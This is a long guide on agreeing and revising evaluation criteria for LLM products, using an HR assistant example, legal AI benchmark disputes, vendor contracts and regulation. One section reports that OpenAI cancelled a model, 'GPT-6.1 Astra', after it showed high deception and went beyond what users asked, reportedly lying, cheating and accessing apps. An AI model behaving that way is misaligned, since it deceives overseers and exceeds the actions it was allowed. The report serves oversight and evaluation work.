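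A better conclusion is that OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give a vague doubt while looking at good numbers. It could have agreed beforehand to delay the launch by two days if two testers shared a doubt, so that people could look for the cause. Nobody knows if two days would have been enough, but the company already knew about the risk of sycophancy, so it would have been an obvious thing to check.

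### GPT-6.1 Astra: bad scores and a cancelled release

Just over seventeen months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. It had been due in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

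Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had serious drawbacks for OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was supposed to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to the journalist Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

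In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that its deception tests were mostly for tracking progress. By September 2026, high levels of deception were a reason to cancel an important release. This is decent evidence that the company kept the part of its promise about letting behaviour problems block a release.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is much weaker evidence on the harder part, which was letting qualitative signals outweigh good metrics. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Researchers' concerns and the test scores therefore agreed, whereas in the GPT-4o case they conflicted. These two cases don't show what OpenAI would do now if a model scored well but a few testers felt uneasy.

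Two cases also can't show how consistent OpenAI is. If it overruled its testers on another release and nothing went wrong, the public would probably never hear about it. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" implies that there was a bar, but doesn't show where it was or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

### A decision table for the staff assistant

The staff assistant's team can avoid P15's silence by filling in a table before anyone runs the test. Every number here is invented, and the rows with 200 questions use questions of the relevant kind:

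| Measure | Pass mark | Who may block | Check first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a confidential document | None in 300 attempts to get one | Employer | Access permissions | Same day |
| Gives a wrong rule on leave or pay | At most 4 in 200 | HR | Old policies in the index | 2 working days |
| Gives part-time staff a wrong rule | At most 4 in 200 | HR | Whether the model receives the contract type | 5 working days |
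| Sends people to HR needlessly | At most 30 in 200 | Staff representatives | System prompt | 10 working days |
| Makes a statement that no passage supports | At most 20 answers in 200 | Nobody | Search results | Monthly review |
| A tester says it feels wrong | No unexplained reports | Any group, for 2 days only | Thirty similar answers | 2 working days |

The first four rows are blocking criteria. Groundedness isn't one here because an unsupported answer may still be correct, and an incorrect answer about leave or pay is already covered by the second row. The engineers still have to investigate a bad groundedness score.

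The pass mark in the row on needless referrals gives users some protection against the employer's caution. The cautious system prompt that produced 40 needless referrals in 200 questions would not meet it.

The deadline is for finding the cause and deciding what to do, since nobody can promise how long a repair will take. The team also needs to agree on what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. For the first four rows, the release stays blocked. A pause over something that just feels wrong ends after two days unless somebody has found a failure they can describe. This gives people time to investigate the doubt without holding up the release indefinitely.

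Suppose HR finds 9 wrong answers among the 200 on leave and pay. The pass mark allows at most 4, so HR blocks the release. The engineers check for old policies first and find that 5 of the 9 answers came from last year's policy. HR removes that document. Because the fix was based on answers to the old questions, reusing them would overstate how well the assistant works, so the team tests it on 200 new ones. This time 3 answers are wrong, and the release goes ahead.

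If the assistant is already in use, blocking can be limited to some topics. For example, the assistant could send all leave questions to HR for a few days while still answering questions about expenses.

### Does everybody get a veto?

An engineer reading the table might reasonably worry that nothing will ever launch, which could happen even if nobody is being difficult. Suppose an acceptable product has a 90% chance of passing each blocking test. If the results are independent, it has an 81% chance of passing two tests, but only a 59% chance of passing five. Real results will be somewhat correlated, so the true chances are probably higher, but every extra blocking test still stops some good releases. P4's advice to van der Maden and colleagues, that evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake", is a good argument for keeping the list of blocking tests short.

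Deliberate obstruction is easier to limit. Apart from the two-day pause, a group listed in the table can block a release only when the product misses a mark that everyone accepted beforehand, so HR can't block one just because somebody dislikes the greeting. A group could still demand an impossible mark, so each mark needs a reason, such as how many false answers a month it would allow.

Some teams will want someone to be able to overrule a block. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks from its models, gives the company's leadership roughly this power. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but has no veto. Leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

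The person with the power to overrule a missed pass mark may also be the person who most wants to launch. Jackson objected that OpenAI made the Astra decision alone, although it had a financial incentive to release the model and its competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to assess these models. An HR tool hardly needs a regulator, but a manager who has promised the board a March launch shouldn't decide whether a missed pass mark matters.

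For the staff assistant, a senior manager from outside the project could overrule a block, provided they give a written reason and a date to review the decision. This will sometimes be the right choice, for example if the new version gives 6 wrong answers to 200 questions about leave and pay and the current version gives 20. The new version exceeds the limit of 4 wrong answers, but blocking it would leave staff with the worse version.

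## Agreeing on tests with an outside vendor

HR can block a release only if the company controls when releases happen. The staff assistant's vendor may run one version for all its customers and update it overnight, and HR might not learn about the update until the assistant gives a wrong answer. The company therefore needs the vendor to agree to the tests and pass marks too, preferably in the contract.

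The vendor and the company each have something the other needs to write a good test. The vendor knows which model it uses, what the system prompt contains and how the product fails for other customers. The company has the policy documents, the questions its staff actually ask, and HR officers who can recognise a wrong answer.

The vendor and the company also have different incentives. The vendor wants a good score to show other buyers. The company has to deal with the harm if the assistant gets the company's unusual rule for part-time staff wrong, a failure that may not affect any other customer.

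### The dispute over legal research tools

Legal research tools search case law and write answers to lawyers' questions. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its tool, and an executive at its rival Thomson Reuters said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions before the test so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad, and they marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it didn't address the question or was correct but gave no citation. A marker who hadn't seen the original labels agreed with 85.4% of them in a sample of 48.

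| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but a lawyer would have received more incomplete answers from Ask Practical Law AI. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of the Lexis+ AI answers were hallucinations, compared with nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

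Both companies have since released newer products, so these figures are too old to use for choosing a tool. The vendors' objections are still relevant because any buyer who tests a product is likely to hear similar ones.

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practice guides instead of case law. The company said in a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that legal research of this kind "is not its intended use". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" claim was about the Westlaw tool.

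Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, which weakened this otherwise fair objection. The company granted access after the study came out, and the tool then hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

Thomson Reuters replied that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real-world questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study had included types of questions its customers rarely or never ask.

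Both figures could be correct. Suppose the tool got 95% of ordinary questions right and 42% of hard ones. If 9% of customers' questions were hard, its overall accuracy would be about 90%. Magesh and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate the error rate in everyday use, and that only the vendors know what lawyers typically ask.

But the unusual questions can't easily explain the whole gap. Eighty of the 202 questions were general legal research, including bar exam questions, and the hallucination rates stayed high on those. Thomson Reuters' reply includes neither its questions nor its marking rules, so an outsider can't work out how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the marking.

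LexisNexis also said its own data suggested a much lower rate. It then used the study in its marketing. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters said was the wrong product to test.

According to the same article, LexisNexis promised only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", not that the tool would be perfect. Magesh and colleagues found this true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A tool could keep that promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant.

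Dahn, Thomson Reuters' head of Westlaw product management, came closer to the researchers' view of the word "hallucinations". In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn preferred "errors" because people often use "hallucinations" only for fabrications, and customers may worry just as much about a real case that doesn't answer the question.

Dahn and Magesh and colleagues still disagreed about how much harm these errors do. Dahn thought a wrong reference in a correct answer posed little risk, since a lawyer who reads the cited case will notice the mistake. The researchers thought misleading citations of real cases could be more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot.

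Dahn also wrote that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors. Lawyers have the training and a professional duty to do this, but an employee asking about leave has neither. The staff assistant's vendor therefore shouldn't be able to excuse an answer that gets a rule wrong by pointing to a notice that tells users to verify everything.

### Tests that vendors can leave

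Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, found a way to address some of the vendors' objections. For its *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, law firms named the tasks they wanted tested and supplied more than 500 samples, with ideal answers and marking criteria. Vendors agreed to take part and entered only the tasks that suited their products.

This division of work is sensible because the firms knew what lawyers need and the vendors could make sure that nobody tested the wrong product. On questions about documents, an assistant from the legal software company Harvey scored 94.8% and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel scored 89.6%, while a control group of lawyers scored 70.1%.

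The vendors could also withdraw from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals had written the report. Harvey withdrew from a task on researching US company filings, which left only one tool in that task. The remaining tool scored 55.2%, while the lawyers scored 70.1%.

Withdrawals can make a market look better than it is. If five products score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 and the bottom two leave, the published average rises from 70 to 80. We don't know whether the products that were actually withdrawn did badly, but their vendors had more reason to leave if they did. Vals also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer.

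The follow-up, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, put 200 legal research questions to three legal tools and ChatGPT in 2025. Vals AI reports that the top tool scored 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but then withdrew, saying the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. The results look much better than those from 2024, but the questions and marking were different, and the results don't show whether the market leaders improved.

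Vendors can also choose which published results to mention. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* cites a Vals study in which CoCounsel outperformed other vendors "in core tasks like document summarization". CoCounsel had the highest score for summarisation in the February report, but Harvey scored higher in the other three tasks CoCounsel entered. A buyer should ask for the results of every task, including any the vendor withdrew from.

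Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark too, and experienced attorneys have reviewed its product on 50 of the tasks. Writing for the company, Alexander (2026) argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that the choice of tasks determines what good performance means. That is true, and it gives buyers a good reason to choose some of the tasks themselves.

### A benchmark built with a vendor

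In 2026, Harvey released a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task about a fictional $458 million takeover. The agent reads eight contracts and other documents, then drafts a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria, and the memo passes only if it meets all of them. If the results were independent, an agent with a 99% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 56% of the time.

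A rubric this strict can still miss a hallucination, because it lists what the memo should contain, and a hallucination may be something added to that. Suppose the staff assistant's rubric requires the five-day limit and the March deadline. An answer that gives both and then invents a right to sell unused leave would get full marks.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a separate version with 120 private tasks, fixes this. It checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis developed this version with Harvey, whose studies had found that hallucinations strongly affected which outputs legal professionals preferred.

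Harvey's contribution was useful because a vendor with many customers can learn what they dislike. But Harvey also supplied the tasks, so the scores are less informative for buyers who do other kinds of work. Somebody has to decide which hallucinations are "material". As with FACTS Grounding, a memo can pass even if it relies on an outdated source, and a zero could mean that the memo was incomplete or that it contained an invented clause.

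Buyers also need to know who ran the test and which version was used. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing v1.1 scores with v1.0. Vals AI runs another version on tasks that Harvey has kept private, and its results aren't comparable with LAB-AA either. A sales presentation that mentions only "Harvey's benchmark" could be referring to any of these versions.

### Terms for the staff assistant

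The staff assistant's company could start from terms like these. The numbers are invented, and a lawyer would have to turn the terms into contract clauses.

| Subject | What the two sides agree |
|---|---|
| Test questions | The company collects 400 real staff questions and shows the vendor 200 |
| Definitions | A "wrong answer" gives a rule that differs from current policy. A "needless referral" sends someone to HR when the documents hold the answer |
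| Reports | Right answers, wrong answers and needless referrals appear as separate counts |
| Changes | The vendor gives 14 days' notice of a new model, system prompt or search method, and provides a trial copy |
| Logs | For a disputed answer, the vendor supplies the question, the retrieved passages, the unfiltered answer and the version within two working days |
| Remedies | The vendor has ten working days to fix a missed pass mark. After that the fee falls, and after 30 days the company may leave |

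The vendor could tune the product to test questions it has seen, so the company should keep some back. But running the test exposes those questions too, because the company has to send them through the vendor's software. Magesh and colleagues had this problem, and warned that a vendor might fix the particular errors they had found without fixing the underlying cause. They kept half of their dataset unpublished for later tests.

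The company can check for this by comparing the assistant's error rates on used questions and on new ones of the same kind. If the assistant gets 3 of 200 used questions wrong and 16 of 200 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

The vendor can reasonably object that hidden questions might be unrepresentative or that HR might mark them wrongly. The two sides should therefore agree on the mix of topics in advance, and the vendor should see every failed answer after marking.

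The vendor will dispute only the answers marked as failures. Suppose HR fails 10 of 200 answers and the vendor gets 3 of those overturned, leaving 7 errors. If HR also mistakenly passed 2% of the other 190 answers, the true number of errors is about 11. Someone should therefore recheck a sample of the passes as well.

Written definitions would prevent another argument like the one over "hallucination-free" citations. They should also make the company responsible for errors that come from its own outdated documents. The vendor may dislike reporting needless referrals because a single accuracy figure is easier to advertise, but it can still advertise that figure elsewhere.

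Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during their study. The staff assistant could also change after it passes its test.

A vendor with hundreds of customers can't keep an old version running for each of them, and its own supplier may retire the model. The vendor may also need to fix a security problem immediately. A notice period with an exception for urgent repairs is therefore more realistic than a right to refuse every update.

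Retesting can be quick. The company can put 200 new questions to both versions and have HR read only the pairs of answers that differ in substance. If 30 pairs differ, HR reads 60 answers, which takes an hour at one minute each. The comparison shows whether the new version is better or worse, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make.

Magesh and colleagues couldn't trace each hallucination to a single cause because the products were closed. Without logs, the company would have the same trouble deciding whether the vendor or HR should fix a wrong leave limit. The vendor may want to protect its system prompt and ranking method, but it can provide the retrieved passages without revealing either, and the passages come from the company's own documents.

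Employees have a stronger objection to logs. Their questions may reveal a pregnancy or a grievance, and they may stop using the assistant if managers can read what they ask. The vendor should remove names from the logs and delete the logs after a fixed period, and only the people investigating a fault should see them.

The contract should also allow the company to run automated tests. LexisNexis' terms prohibited automated access, so the researchers had to paste their questions in by hand.

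**Remedies.** The fee should fall if the assistant gives too many wrong answers or makes too many needless referrals, so that the vendor can't avoid the penalty just by making the assistant more cautious.

Vendors will resist unlimited liability for a cheap product, and a cap seems reasonable. The right to end the contract is probably worth more to the company than a small refund, which wouldn't help an employee who has lost five days of leave.

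Testing takes a lot of work. Vals estimated that marking its first study by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours. Daniel Ho, who worked on the Stanford study, told the legal technology reporter Lerner that such an evaluation is "incredibly resource-intensive". He also said that companies should provide evidence when they claim their systems don't hallucinate.

A fair arrangement would be for the company to pay for the first test and the vendor to pay for retests after its own updates. The vendor may reply that this will raise everyone's prices, and it will to some extent.

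A company of two thousand people may also lack the bargaining power to get all these terms. If it has to choose, it should keep its own test questions and insist on a short contract. Those two terms at least let it find out whether the product has got worse and leave if it has.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

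This duty doesn't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU published amendments to the Act on July 24, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For high-risk systems built into products, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028. It explains that the EU wanted technical standards to be available before the requirements took effect.

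Annex III includes systems that help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. The staff assistant probably falls outside it as long as it only answers questions about policy.

Even for a high-risk system, Article 15 doesn't specify a metric or set a minimum score. A vendor could perhaps declare only the share of attempted answers that match a reference, and not how often the system declines to answer. Buyers who want both figures should still ask for them in the contract.

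US federal agencies have more specific instructions about documents, but they also have a lot of freedom over metrics. Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies to any LLM that an agency buys. It is mainly about making sure that models are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

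- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often includes benchmark scores
- resources for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

An agency that wants more information may ask for benchmark scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. The memo doesn't specify a benchmark or a pass mark. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

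Some of the memo's other terms resemble the staff assistant's. The memo says agencies should consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features. They should also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible, and notes that a reseller may know much less about a model than its developer.

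In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause that would have given the buyer more control over testing. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the clause would have let the government run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks. Contractors would have had to report incidents within 72 hours and preserve the logs.

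After industry objected, the GSA published a revised proposal in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the revision. Contractors were still commenting on the proposal in August.

A private company could ask for the same right to test, but few have the government's bargaining power. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the March draft would even have overridden sellers' commercial terms on AI.

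## Recording the agreement and revising it

A vendor contract may last for years, but the agreement on what the evaluation should measure can break down much sooner. As HR officers read more answers, they may notice faults that nobody listed, and the engineer who knew why a low groundedness score couldn't block a release may take another job.

The questions staff ask also change. Suppose 4 of the 200 questions in the staff assistant's first test were about working abroad, and six months later 30 of every 200 questions staff ask are about it. If the assistant gets a third of these wrong, it would make about one such error on the old test but ten in every 200 questions from staff.

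Models also improve, so a pass mark that was ambitious in March can be easy by September. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that teams have to keep renegotiating what counts as success for these products, partly because models change so quickly.

The team therefore has to be able to change its criteria, without letting whoever dislikes the latest score rewrite them.

### Criteria drift

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs and then looks for automatic checks that match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine people who had built LLM products each tried it for up to 40 minutes. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to identify and describe well-known people and things in 100 tweets.

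The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered some of those criteria only while grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they accepted lists in which most items were proper nouns.

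The original rule may have been too strict, or they may have been getting used to a mediocre model. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, and a team revising its own criteria will often have the same trouble.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced. That is plausible, but the 40-minute sessions were too short to test it.

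In a later, longer experiment, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They were not warned that one idea would appear in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. Individual ratings changed much more. Test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded the noise.

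Despite the paper's title, this is stronger evidence that people are inconsistent than that their standards move in one direction. The weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same. But they had to use eight fixed scales, so they couldn't add criteria, as several of EvalGen's users wanted to do.

If an HR officer passes an answer in March and fails it in June, that reversal alone means very little, but ten in the same direction would justify a meeting.

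Practice may not fix the inconsistency either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people judging chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another.

### What to write down

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, only six of whom described documenting their evaluation practices. Thirteen described alignment work, so at least seven talked about reaching agreement without mentioning a record of it. They may have kept one and not thought it worth mentioning.

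P15, whose colleagues settled on groundedness, was one of the six. Her team wrote "AI performance metrics cards", which standardised definitions across products. She also described "a portfolio of records made of decisions" about why the team had chosen particular measurements. Documenting this wasn't easy, because "people are not used to documenting things".

A metric card records what the team agreed to measure, and a decision record explains why. A new HR officer could learn from the card that the assistant may give at most 20 unsupported answers in 200. Without the decision record, the officer wouldn't know that users accepted this measure only because the team also agreed to count needless referrals. Somebody could then drop the referral count to save time without realizing that this undoes the agreement.

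*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a template of 45 questions on five cards for teams that use a model as a judge. On the Evaluation Criteria Card, the team records what it is trying to evaluate, how it chose and validated its criteria, what those criteria miss, whose values they embed, and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. On other cards, it records the judge's version and whether the criteria changed during tuning.

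These are good questions, drawn from a review of the research literature, but it is still unclear whether answering them leads to better evaluations. Forty-five is too many for an HR tool. None is about who disagreed, which is probably the most useful thing to know about a measure that people had to negotiate. "Whose values do they embed?" comes closest, but a team could answer "the company's" without recording any disagreement.

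A shorter card for the staff assistant might look like this, with invented details:

| Entry | Groundedness, version 1.0, agreed 3 March |
|---|---|
| Concept | The retrieved passages support everything the answer states as fact |
| Method | A model judge checks each factual statement. One unsupported statement fails the answer. Advice and "I don't have that information" don't count |
| Pass mark | At most 20 failures in 200 answers. A miss starts an investigation but doesn't block a release |
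| Why this measure | It helps engineers find search failures, and HR doesn't have to write model answers |
| What it misses | Outdated policies, missing exceptions, true answers that don't help |
| Who objected | Staff representatives: "It can pass and I still have to email HR." |
| What they got | A separate limit on needless referrals, which can block a release |
| Judge | Model version, prompt version, and agreement with HR on 50 labelled answers |
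| Next review | 1 September, or when the vendor changes the model |

The objectors should write their own row, or at least approve it. An engineer summarising the complaint from memory might reduce it to "some concerns about helpfulness", which wouldn't explain why the referral limit exists.

### How AA-Omniscience changed

Public benchmarks also need revision, and their maintainers revise them publicly. The AA-Omniscience test that Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025 had 6,000 questions, twice as many as the current version. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 in October, it said it had removed saturated questions, which had become too easy to be informative, and questions it had already made public. It had also added new questions and revised ambiguous or mistaken ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so some models must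 have dropped much further than most.

No model had got worse. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines the rest. Its net score is 40 (60% right minus 20% wrong). If the testers remove 100 easy questions it got right, it has 500 right and 200 wrong out of 900, and its score drops to 33.3 although its answers are the same.

Artificial Analysis shows each model's old and new scores side by side, with a note that lower scores reflect "the dataset change, not model regression". Without that note, a buyer comparing a September score with a November one might blame the vendor for the drop.

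Adding two points to every new score wouldn't make the new scores comparable with the old ones, because Claude Fable 5.1 seems to have gained about three points, judging by the rates published for each version. The announcement also didn't break the change down by cause, so outsiders can't separate the effect of fixing mistakes from that of removing easy questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) is a better example to follow for a small revision. The index checks whether companies that host a model preserve its accuracy. The announcement lists the changes to one of its tests, which were corrected answers to two questions, an updated model for checking answers, and an increase from 10 to 25 repeats. It also states that raw scores from the two versions of that test aren't directly comparable, and compares 48 sets of results scored under both.

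### Revising without moving the goalposts

The staff assistant's team could adopt these rules before anyone has a reason to want them changed. Nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Review the criteria every six months, and also when the vendor changes the model or HR rewrites a major policy.
2. Don't change a criterion while a release is waiting for its result.
3. Number each version, and record the reason for the change, who asked for it and who objected.
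4. Rescore old answers under the new rules before they take effect.
5. Don't loosen or drop a criterion without the agreement of the group that asked for it.

Revisions can be hard to time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back changes to its Intelligence Index to keep it stable through several major model launches. It then released an interim update because models were improving so fast. A company with one product can time revisions more easily, since it can usually make them between releases.

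The second rule will occasionally block a release for a bad reason, such as an error in HR's own answer key. The senior manager who can overrule a block can then do so in writing.

The stated reason for changing a criterion should be about the criterion itself, so "we missed the pass mark" isn't enough. It helps to ask the person proposing the change whether they would still want it if it made the score worse.

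Rescoring matters most when the assistant and the rules change at about the same time. Say the engineers discover that many answers fail on groundedness because they include HR's email address, which comes from the system prompt and not from a retrieved passage. Nobody thought of this in March. Version 1.1 therefore accepts contact details from the system prompt. The team scores 200 answers from each release under both versions:

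| Failures in 200 answers | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| March assistant | 24 | 12 |
| September assistant | 31 | 18 |

Under either version, the assistant did slightly worse in September than in March. The increase in failures could be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. Somebody who compares the two published scores will still report one, because the published count fell from 24 failures to 18.

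The pass mark has also become looser. Half of March's failures involved only email addresses, so allowing 20 failures under version 1.1 lets through about twice as many real failures as before. A limit of about 10 would be closer to what the groups agreed.

For rescoring, the team needs the old answers and the passages that the search returned for them. If the vendor deletes its logs after a fixed period to protect employees' privacy, the team has to set aside a small anonymous sample before then.

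### When the judge changes

When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly because the grading had improved.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to detect this kind of change. At regular intervals, the team has the current judge rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Since the answers and labels never change, a drop in the judge's agreement with the labels must come from a change in the judge.

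In Li's experiments, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs where a different Gemini model had replaced the original judge, and in 110 of 120 runs after a switch to a stricter judging prompt. A common alternative, which repeats a significance test every time a new result arrives, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li's statistics are more elaborate than an HR tool needs. Rescoring the 50 answers on the groundedness card once a month would probably catch any large change. A new leave policy won't invalidate those labels, because they depend only on the passages stored with each answer. But labels for whether a rule is correct go out of date, and HR has to update them.

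The opposite problem is a judge that keeps giving the same verdicts after the criteria change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of marking criteria for 1,000 health conversations without changing the answers. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so in only 16.8% of cases involving the model Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been poor, although the researchers checked them by hand.

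After version 1.1 is adopted, an engineer should give the judge ten answers that previously failed only because of an email address. If most of them still fail, then regardless of what is written on the card, the new wording isn't working.

### Whether revision hurts the weaker groups

Repeated revision may favour whoever can keep attending meetings. Managers and vendors attend reviews as part of their jobs. The part-time employee who argued for a separate pass mark may not be working that day, and the others could merge it into the overall figure to simplify the report. That employee might be better served by a fixed criterion than by a fair procedure for changing it.

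But early criteria are often wrong, and the weaker groups may be the ones who suffer. Freezing IBM's first list, which left out tone and completeness, would have protected only the people who wrote it. Criteria drift strengthens the case for revision, since a list written before anyone has read many answers is partly guesswork. The people who tried EvalGen worked alone with nothing at stake, though, so that study doesn't show that groups revise their criteria fairly.

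It seems best to make measures easy to add but hard to loosen. Any group should be able to propose a new measure at a review and have it reported from then on, but it shouldn't automatically become a blocking criterion. Loosening or dropping a criterion should require the consent of the group that asked for it, which is another reason to record who asked for each one.

A group could use that power to keep a bad rule. Suppose HR decides that questions about bullying should always go to a person, even when the documents contain an answer. The existing definition counts each of those referrals as needless, so the assistant exceeds its limit of 30 in 200. Staff representatives might still refuse to change the definition because they suspect that HR will go on to do the same with other topics.

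HR has a good reason, and the representatives' suspicion is understandable. If they can't agree, the senior manager could approve an exception for bullying alone and have the team report the count under both definitions for the next six months. If referrals on other topics go up too, the representatives will have the figures to prove it.
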